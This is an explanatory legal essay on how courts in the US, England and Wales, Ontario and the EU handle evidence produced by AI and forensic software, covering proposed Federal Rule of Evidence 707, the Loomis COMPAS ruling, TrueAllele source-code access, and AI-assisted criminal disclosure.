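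Using a chatbot does not automatically disqualify an expert. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer testified that a maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, was defectively designed. He had asked ChatGPT about his conclusions after finishing his report. The federal judge saw little risk in this and admitted the testimony, because the opinion came from his own analysis and decades of experience. By contrast, the expert in *Jackson* could not have produced his figures without the two programs.

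Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, sees no sign in such cases that judges have difficulty applying *Daubert* to AI. His view is fair for cases like *Jackson* and *Weber*, where the expert plainly could not defend the tool. Those rulings are weaker evidence of how a judge would handle an expert who gives a confident but partly wrong account of a complicated model.

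### Evidence without an expert

Rule 702 governs witnesses who testify as experts. It does not clearly apply if a police officer who knows only how to operate the machine presents its result, or if a party submits a printout without a witness.

| How the output reaches the jury | Rule that clearly applies | What the party offering it must show |
|---|---|---|
| An expert relies on it | 702 | More likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert applied it reliably |
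| A lay witness who ran the program presents it | 901(b)(9) | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the program gives accurate results |
| A printout comes with a certificate | 902(13) | A qualified person's written statement to the same effect |

The last two rules concern authentication, meaning proof that an item is what the party claims it is. Their standard is lower because the judge only has to find that a jury could reasonably think the result is accurate, even if the judge is not convinced.

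*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how low that standard can be. A woman suspected that someone was stealing her mail. She tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed it to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's address. He objected that she could not explain how an AirTag works, but the appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient foundation for the evidence. Few people would doubt the result, since AirTags are familiar and a single position on a map is easy to check. But if one successful test by a user is enough, a police officer could also vouch for a face recognition program after using it successfully once.

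The same rules can lead a judge to exclude evidence. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that European police had intercepted. Defence experts asserted that someone had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets and that the files had changed several times before the defence received them. The prosecution had only a general certificate that the files were copies from a storage device, and admitted it had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the data. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence of accuracy, for example from someone with personal knowledge. Capra comments that the judge arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity, probably because no rule requires all evidence to be reliable.

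People disagree about how often parties exploit the gap. At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the US Department of Justice said the problem was anticipated but had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, software for extracting data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if investigators then use an AI tool to find patterns in the contents or infer who is connected to whom, the tool is doing work that an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised on the rule, warned that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

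### The proposal for Rule 707

The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023. It drafted a new Rule 707 rather than add a section to Rule 702, which covers all experts and had just been amended. The draft appeared for public comment in August 2025 in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, the draft would require the output to meet Rule 702's four requirements whenever a human witness giving the same conclusion would have to meet them. It exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers and electronic scales.

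The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and had received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, 27 opposed it and two were unclassified.

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 included the American College of Trial Lawyers, an association of experienced courtroom lawyers. The college considered the rule necessary to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

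Opponents objected to the rule for different reasons. Some thought it premature. The Justice Department preferred no rule, arguing that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, feared that the text would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). Other commenters worried that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to do without one.

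Rule 707 would have made such evidence harder to admit than the authentication rules do, so in principle the fear seems misplaced. It is more justified where the judge would otherwise have insisted on an expert. Once the judge admits an output, the other side may also have nobody to cross-examine, a problem that John Siffert, a committee member, and two co-authors pointed out in a December 2025 article. The committee responded by suggesting that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

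Many commenters also thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much, since it could include emails and faxes.

### The redraft of May 2026

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee considered three revised versions. The first would always require an expert to prove to the judge that the output was reliable. The third would also require an expert at trial, making it little different from Rule 702. Members preferred the second, which would ordinarily require the party to provide an expert but would let the judge rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances". Such proof might include convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate.

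The preferred version also:

- sets out the four reliability requirements in full
- replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence"
- requires reasonable notice to the other side
- drops the exemption for simple instruments
- exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps

The redraft comes with a proposed committee note, the official commentary that judges consult when they apply a rule. Under the note, the judge should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, and what records the system keeps. The judge should also consider whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opponent has enough information about how it works. A second expert would need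 much of the same information to re-examine the evidence. A defence lawyer could therefore use the note to argue that missing logs count against admitting the evidence, and not only against its weight.

It is harder to decide whether to admit a result when nobody can explain how the model reached it. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue in *Machines Like Me* (2024) that judges should exclude the output of neural networks because *Daubert* requires them to assess the method as well as the result. One of their examples is a program that could tell huskies from wolves only because the photographs of huskies tended to have snow in the background.

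Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney are more willing to accept tests in place of a full explanation. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), they borrow a question from a well-known AI textbook about whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. They add that nobody appeared to have published tests of generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*.

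The husky example partly supports testing. Pictures of huskies on grass and wolves in snow would have exposed the fault without anyone understanding the network. But someone would first have had to think of that test, and an explanation that highlighted the snow could have suggested it.

The proposed note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved the process reliable. The party can still prove this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, through validation studies for example, that it has a low error rate. For a face recognition program, the dispute would then be about whether the tests used images as poor as the one in the case, rather than about how the network works internally.

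The committee did not publish the redraft for comment. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it further in the autumn with technical experts and practising lawyers, partly to get advice on how to define AI. Furman reports that the committee also hoped to learn whether it needed a rule.

### October 2026 and after

When the panels met in Boston on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The redraft had borrowed its definition from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. Under that definition, a spreadsheet that applies the PSA's points might count as AI. The original phrase had the same problem, so changing the label has not settled which programs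 the rule would cover.

The committee is also considering a separate rule on deepfakes, although only 15 of 931 judges in a federal survey had dealt with a challenge to a deepfake.

Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The concerns included the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 is therefore still a proposal. The redraft would need another round of public comment, and a federal rule published in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. Until a rule takes effect, a party facing machine output offered without an expert has to argue from the existing rules, as the defence did successfully in *Gogic* and unsuccessfully in *Gafford*.

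### Treating the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would instead close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current hearing and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Witnesses generally may not repeat such statements unless an exception applies. Bellin argues that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a human acquaintance had told the officer the same thing, the defence could object that it was hearsay.

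The committee thinks hearsay law is poorly suited to machine-generated evidence because its main remedy for an unreliable statement is cross-examining the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. It considers the dangers of AI output closer to those of expert evidence, such as faulty data or a method that does not work.

That is a good reason not to expect existing hearsay law to solve the problem, but it is a weaker objection to Bellin's reform. Nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, so courts exclude the witness's statement unless an exception applies. Bellin wants courts to exclude AI outputs by default too, and he stresses that some would still be admissible.

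Much would depend on the hearsay exceptions. Some rest on assumptions about people, such as that someone who has just had a shock has no time to invent a story, and make no sense for software. Others transfer more easily. The business records exception depends on whether a record is routine and trustworthy, and the residual exception requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. But to decide whether a face match was trustworthy, a judge would need to know about the system's validation and error rates, which Rule 707 would also cover. The proposal would make exclusion the clear default, but judges would still have to assess the science, and lawmakers would still have to define artificial intelligence.

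### The presumption in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales apply a rebuttable common-law presumption that a computer was working properly at the relevant time. If the defence raises evidence that it was not, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But the defence must first find that evidence, which is difficult when someone else owns the system.

The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. This requirement was often easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal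 Evidence Act 1999, after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, concluded that it served no useful purpose.

The Post Office cases have since made the presumption notorious. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 people who ran or worked in those branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

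In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether the law on computer evidence in criminal cases should change. The call, which closed that April, collected views but did not itself change the law. Lawal and colleagues proposed their three tiers of scrutiny in response.

The government has pointed out that Horizon also involved failures to disclose, and the Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. This matters because a prosecutor who conceals known bugs can mislead a court under either rule. But the presumption and the failures to disclose also reinforced each other, because branch managers needed evidence of faults to challenge the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. If the Post Office had needed to prove in each contested case that Horizon was reliable, it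 would have had more reason to look for faults, though a witness like the one in *Shephard* might still have satisfied the court.

The presumption that a computer was working properly also addresses only part of the problem with statistical tools. A face recognition program with no faults can still return only wrong candidates, and proof that the computer was working properly would not show how often that happens. English courts separately require expert opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, so a DNA analyst cannot rely on the presumption alone.

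### Ontario's draft rules

The Canadian province of Ontario is closer than the US federal courts to adopting rules specific to AI-generated evidence, though only for civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has submitted proposals to the Attorney General for approval, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the group that drafted them. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the committee expected to have the text in November 2026.

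The drafting group consulted civil lawyers in 2025 on four proposals: a definition of AI, requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, a process for challenging authenticity, and a process for AI outputs in expert reports. The proposals would require a party to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and what prompts the party used. Under the third proposal, if an opponent challenged the authenticity of AI-generated or AI-modified evidence, it would be inadmissible unless the party offering it showed, on the balance of probabilities, that its value as proof exceeded its prejudicial effect.

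The Toronto Lawyers' Association questioned the need for special rules, arguing that existing rules, case law and legislation could cover AI. The US Justice Department made much the same argument against Rule 707. But some lawyers who regularly deal with fabricated recordings doubted that existing law was adequate.

Ontario's proposals have a clear advantage over both versions of Rule 707 because they cover expert reports as well as evidence without an expert. In *Weber*, the expert could not remember what he had typed, and Ontario's duty to disclose prompts would have exposed this before he testified. The duty to disclose training methods may be harder to fulfil. A party that buys access to a commercial model can save its own prompts, but only the vendor knows in detail how it trained the model, and the vendor may consider that a trade secret.

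## Can the other side see how the tool works?

A company that sells a tool to courts or police may refuse to reveal how it works, even when someone's sentence or conviction depends on the output. The best-known case involving a secret risk-score formula is Eric Loomis's appeal in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him had seen his COMPAS risk score but not the formula behind it, which the company would not reveal.

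### A sentence and a secret formula

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to the less serious charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

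Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He made three arguments that the use of the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis argued that he could not tell whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and earlier courts had found it unfair to sentence people using reports they could not read. The court replied that Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including his 12 previous arrests. Loomis could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

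He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and said that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. But it considered the score useful as one factor among several. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the other facts, and noted that the state's corrections department predicted its own staff would disagree with about 10% of scores.

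Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS took his sex into account. He said the program treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court decided that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Men reoffend more often on average, so including sex can improve a tool's predictions, but whether COMPAS did this well depended on a formula the court had not seen.

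### The court's limits and warnings

The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may help a judge decide whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

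Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
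- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing

The limits are hard to apply because some of these decisions overlap. When a judge decides that someone like Loomis cannot live safely in the community, the result is prison. The warnings also advise caution without specifying how much less weight judges should give the score. A judge who reads that the formula is secret still can't tell whether a score of 8 should have been 7 or 3.

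The Supreme Court relied partly on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A defendant can hardly disprove such a statement. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The case was therefore a poor test of what should happen when a secret score makes a sentence longer.

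Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also revealed that the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about COMPAS, and she called the refusal a mistake. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

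### What a defendant can learn from his answers

The court was right that a defendant who can see his answers can find errors in them. If the report lists 12 arrests and he has had only 10, he can prove it. But he also needs to know whether the error affected his score. He could work this out with the PSA by subtracting the points himself, but with COMPAS he cannot tell whether two fewer arrests would lower his score by three points or leave it unchanged. The ruling also gave him no right to have the program run again with the correct number.

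The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down. He could not show how much the error had affected his score because the weights were secret.

Correct answers can also produce a bad score. The program might compare the defendant with an unsuitable group, give too much weight to his youth or contain a coding fault, and checking the 21 answers would not reveal any of these problems. Those answers covered only his criminal history, while the scores also made limited use of other information, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. The court also suggested that Loomis could point to facts that contradicted the score. This would let him ask the judge to give the score less weight, but it would not help him find a mistake in the calculation.

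By contrast, a 2019 Idaho law requires pretrial risk tools to be transparent and bars their builders and users from citing trade secrecy to block a request for information in a criminal case.

### The request for TrueAllele's code

New Jersey's appeals court was less willing to accept secrecy when prosecutors wanted to use a DNA program against a man accused of murder. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found two guns and a ski mask along the men's escape routes.

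Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele. Its analysis linked Pickett to one gun and the mask, but did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

No New Jersey court had ruled on TrueAllele before, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing on whether specialists generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for:

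- the source code of the version used in the case, and any other software it depended on
- documents on the program's design, testing, faults and changes
- the data behind the validation studies, including false positives and crashes
- the records of the analysis in Pickett's case

Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that rivals could profit from seeing his. He argued that the defence already had enough material, including more than thirty validation studies and publications, and that Cybergenetics let people test the program online. He estimated that, at ten lines an hour, someone would need about eight and a half years to read the 170,000 lines of code.

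Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code. Its first terms included video surveillance and a requirement that the expert hand over their notes. The company and the prosecution later dropped some conditions, but the two sides still disagreed about the following points.

| Issue | Prosecution's terms | Defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes only, with no photographs or copying | Notes, extracts and screenshots of relevant lines |
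| Working conditions | Supervised inspection at the prosecutor's office | A separate computer supplied by the company, with any software the expert needs |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, with $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for a deliberate breach |

Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert, objected that he could not run the code or consult specialists in biology and statistics by email. The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, noting that Adams could look at the code in person and take notes.

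### Why the appeal court ordered access

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that if the prosecution's expert relies on new probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant may examine the source code and development records to challenge the software's reliability at a *Frye* hearing. A protective order would limit who could see the material and how they could use it.

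To get access, the defendant must show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets and anything unusual about the case. Pickett succeeded largely because Adams explained in a 24-page declaration what he needed and why. In an earlier case about a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets, the same court set aside an order to produce the algorithms because the defence had offered nothing concrete to support it.

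The judges were not satisfied with the validation studies. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had given professional guidance on the seventh. None of the studies had examined whether the source code correctly carried out the published method.

The court also pointed out that an expert can check a breathalyser's reading against a blood test, but has no true value against which to check a likelihood ratio. Reading the code was therefore the closest substitute for such a comparison. This argument is persuasive for modest errors, which tests on known samples can miss, but weaker for large ones, which those tests can reveal when the tool gives high ratios to the wrong people.

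The court's statements about other programs were less well supported. It stated that independent reviewers of STRmix's code had uncovered false results in 60 cases. But Queensland's analysts had noticed that fault in their own results, and the developers say that most of the 60 ratios did not change. The judges acknowledged later in the opinion that testing had first detected STRmix's errors.

The judges used Perlin's own estimate against the prosecution when they considered the terms of inspection. They reasoned that if reading the code would take more than eight years, an expert could not examine it properly with only a pen and paper. They also knew of no protective order with such rigid terms. A model order for patent cases in northern California, where competing technology companies often sue each other, has no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code.

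The appeal court sent the case back without deciding whether TrueAllele was reliable. *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings on access, shows that the trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021 and that a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later. It lists nothing further in the case.

### Courts that refused access

Most courts have sided with the company. Its list covers 24 state cases, and a production order appears to have survived in only two of them, *Pickett* and a Virginia case, *Watson*. A California trial judge also granted access, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2015. Since *Pickett*, courts have ruled in two other cases on the list and refused access in both, one in Pennsylvania in October 2021 and one in Georgia, *State v. Deeds*, on 12 February 2026. The company may have left cases out, but nothing on its list suggests that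 other states are following New Jersey.

The refusals began with *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), in which a Pennsylvania appeal court accepted that scientists could validate a program without its source code. The court relied on two published studies but did not mention that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts cited *Foley* without looking much further, and the New Jersey judges compared this line of decisions to a house of cards. None of those courts considered whether the code did what Cybergenetics claimed.

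The court in *Foley* also made a weak argument about trade secrets, reasoning that nobody could sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. A defence expert who reads the code under a protective order does not make the program available to anyone else, so laboratories would still have to buy it.

The trial judge in the Nebraska case *State v. Simmer* heard expert testimony and addressed the source code when ruling on whether to admit the TrueAllele evidence. The Nebraska Supreme Court affirmed in November 2019.

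John Wakefield, a defendant in New York, argued that his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him entitled him to access TrueAllele's source code. In 2019, a mid-level appeal court agreed that the program's output counted as testimony, but it treated Perlin as the witness, and the defence had been able to question him. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022, reasoning that source code is not a witness that anyone can cross-examine.

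That is a sensible reading of a right designed for human witnesses, but it does not solve the practical problem. A lawyer can ask Perlin whether the code contains a fault, and he may honestly answer that he knows of none. Without the code, the lawyer has little basis to challenge that answer.

### Do forensic companies need this secrecy?

The companies' strongest argument is commercial. Writing a DNA program takes years of work, and a rival that could read the finished code could skip much of that work. If courts regularly gave code to outsiders, investors might put less money into better forensic tools, which would also hurt defendants whom those tools could clear.

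Wexler replies that protective orders already deal with this risk. When one company sues another, civil courts often use them to let a direct competitor's expert examine the code. A person accused of murder is much less likely than a competitor to use the code to start a software business. She thinks companies should get the same protection in criminal cases, but no special privilege to withhold relevant evidence.

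Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, go further and argue that secrecy from the defence does little for innovation. The two main economic aims of trade secret law are to discourage companies from spending money on spying and on defences against it, and to stop rivals from copying work they did not pay for. A court order to disclose code involves no spying. Copying is also less of a threat than in ordinary markets, they argue, because laboratories want software that courts have already admitted. Each favourable ruling makes the next one easier to win, which gives established products an advantage over copies.

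They add that secrecy can distort the market. Police and crime laboratories buy these programs on behalf of the public, but they benefit directly from solving cases and only indirectly from avoiding wrongful convictions. Defence challenges are supposed to correct for this, but they work poorly when the defence cannot see how the program was built.

The argument about established products may be overstated. TrueAllele won its early rulings before STRmix was widely used in the United States, but STRmix has since become common there. This history better supports Wexler's position, because STRmix kept spreading after outside experts had inspected its code, at least once under a protective order.

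Some risk of leaks remains because few people have the skills to review this code. Adams has reviewed both STRmix and FST, and an expert cannot forget one program's methods before examining another. A judge can bar experts with a commercial interest in competing software, as Pickett's lawyers proposed, and can punish a breach of confidentiality as contempt of court. Proving that an idea in a rival's program came from a confidential inspection would be harder. Even so, the companies have offered little evidence that such leaks happen, while a defendant without access to the code may spend years in prison because of an error that defense experts had no chance to look for.

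Protective orders can also disadvantage other defendants. Pickett's proposed order would have allowed his experts to use the material only for his defence. If they had found a fault, a defendant in another county whose case involved the same software might not have learned of it. Judges could reduce this problem by letting experts report faults to other courts without publishing the code.

Congress has considered removing the privilege. Mark Takano, a Democratic representative from California, introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. None of the bills became law. The 2021 version would have abolished the trade secret privilege for relevant evidence in criminal cases, given defendants access to the source code of forensic software and set up standards for testing it. However, the ban on the privilege applied only to "the United States courts", meaning the federal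 ones. State courts, which heard all 24 cases on Cybergenetics' list, would have needed their own rules.

### Face searches and government programs

The defence may need information about a tool even when prosecutors do not offer its output at trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, police used a face recognition search to identify Francisco Arteaga as a possible suspect, and witnesses then picked him out from photographs. The prosecution argued that the search had only provided a lead. The New Jersey appeal court followed *Pickett* and held that the defence was entitled to information about the search, including the software's error rates, the analyst's qualifications and the other possible matches.

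This information was probably more useful to Arteaga than the source code would have been, since a jury can understand a list of candidates without knowing how a neural network compares faces. It is also relevant to the witnesses' reliability, because when a search returns a man who merely looks like the robber, honest witnesses can mistake him for the robber too.

In its BOSCO judgment of September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court extended access to source code beyond the parties to a case. It ordered the government to give Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, the code for BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had requested the code under freedom of information law, and the government had refused on grounds that included intellectual property and security.

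Public access avoids the main drawback of a protective order, because anyone who finds a fault can tell everyone affected. But BOSCO was a government program that applied fixed legal rules. A court might weigh the interests differently if a private company owned the software and sold it to several countries. Publishing the code of a trained network would also explain much less.

### When software chooses what the defence sees

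In England and Wales, police software may soon help decide which evidence the defence receives. Prosecutors must disclose any material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, even if they do not plan to use it at trial. A police disclosure officer examines the material, lists what the prosecution will not use and alerts the prosecutor to items that may need disclosing.

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (July 2026) responds to reviews by the barrister Jonathan Fisher and the retired judge Brian Leveson. The government says it will amend the official code of practice so that software can help to find relevant material, pick out items that may meet the disclosure test and help the prosecutor review large collections. The code will also make clear that nobody has to examine every item by hand. The government describes the technology as an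 aid to professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

Small error rates can add up over those three steps. Suppose a phone contains 100 messages that would help the defence, and each step passes on 90% of those it receives. The first leaves 90 messages, the second 81 and the third about 73. Perhaps nobody will ever read the other 27. The defence will not know that they exist, so it will have nothing to dispute, unlike a defendant who is shown a DNA result.

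Fisher wanted the prosecution to tell the defence more about its software. In the more serious cases, which go to the Crown Court, prosecutors already prepare a document explaining how they will handle disclosure. He recommended that this document also describe the technology they used and how they checked its quality, and that an officer certify that the software was set up correctly and used competently.

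The government accepted the fuller document in principle, but not the certificate. After police and prosecutors raised concerns, it decided that any such information should refer to checks across the whole organisation. Those checks could show that a program usually works well, but not that, in a particular case, an officer had entered the right dates or the program had correctly interpreted the slang in the messages.

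For the most complex cases, Fisher proposed a procedure in which prosecutors would give full details of how they had configured the software. A judge could order more information, and a hearing would decide what the defence could learn about the software and whether the defence could use it. The government has committed only to exploring a pilot.

It also plans to test software that helps write the lists of undisclosed material, which defence lawyers use to decide what to request. If one program overlooks an important message and another describes it badly, the lawyers may have no reason to ask for it.

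The government will ask the committee responsible for criminal procedure rules to consider whether judges deciding on late requests for material should take into account how far the defence engaged with the prosecution's disclosure document. This would be reasonable if the document explained the search well, but otherwise defendants could be penalised for failing to challenge a method they knew little about.

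The government has promised a protocol that will make the use of AI in disclosure auditable, but it has not yet specified the records. To test a selection, the defence would need at least:

- a list of the devices and accounts that police searched, and anything they excluded beforehand
- the program's version, settings, search terms and any written instructions to an AI model
- the score or rule that determined which items a person would read
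- a log of the items that people opened and what they decided
- the results of a manual check on a random sample of the items that the software set aside

The sample matters because the other records cannot show how much the software missed. Suppose the software sets aside 900,000 messages, and a reviewer reads a random 1,500 of them and finds none that would help the defence. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the share of helpful messages is then about 3 divided by 1,500, or 0.2%. At that limit, the software would have missed 1,800 helpful messages, any one of which could support an alibi.

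A random sample therefore has to be combined with searches aimed at the defence's account of events. If the defendant says he was at his sister's house, the searches could start with her name, her address and the times of the visit. Giving his lawyers the whole phone might expose the private life of a complainant or witness, so the prosecution could run the searches for them and record what each one returned.

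## Is there a legal right to an explanation and to a human decision?

Disclosure mainly helps defendants who can pay an expert to study the material. Other defendants might settle for an explanation of how the tool affected the decision, and for a decision made by a person. EU law partly protects both interests, through three laws with different tests. The newest, the AI Act, does not yet fully bind most courts and police forces.

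An invented case shows how the tests work. A judge must decide whether to detain a man before trial. The probation service has run a risk tool and put a "high" score in the file. The judge is free to reject the score. He reads the file for two minutes, orders detention and gives the score as one of his reasons.

### Which court and police tools count as high-risk?

Most duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists such systems under eight points, three of which are relevant here. Point 1 includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face from a security camera. Point 6 covers law enforcement, including tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. Point 8 includes tools that help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or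 apply the law to a case.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret these categories. Two of the Commission's web pages, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, give examples:

| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Reoffending score in a criminal court | High-risk, with no exception |
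| Checking whether police video has been altered | High-risk |
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Sorting incoming claims by type of case | On the list, but exempt |
| Comparing marks on a bullet with a database | Not high-risk |
| Enhancing an image or recovering data from a phone | Not high-risk |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk |
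| Searching case evidence or building a timeline from it | Not high-risk |

The exemption in the fifth row comes from Article 6(3). A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving a person's finished work, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft doesn't address could qualify. The exemption cannot cover a reoffending score because, under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

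The Commission reads the exemption fairly strictly for courts. If a program that sorts claims also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses the exemption, even if court staff review the recommendation. A vendor also cannot get the exemption by splitting a product into harmless parts. If a system extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision, the Commission would judge it by what those parts do together.

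It is more lenient toward forensic tools, and its reasoning is open to challenge. It treats bullet comparison as a database search rather than an evaluation of the evidence's reliability, but the search result may become the main evidence against someone. Image enhancement can create part of the resemblance that leads to a face match, and a program that searches case evidence can miss the message that supports an alibi. These errors can do as much damage as a wrong answer from a program that detects altered video.

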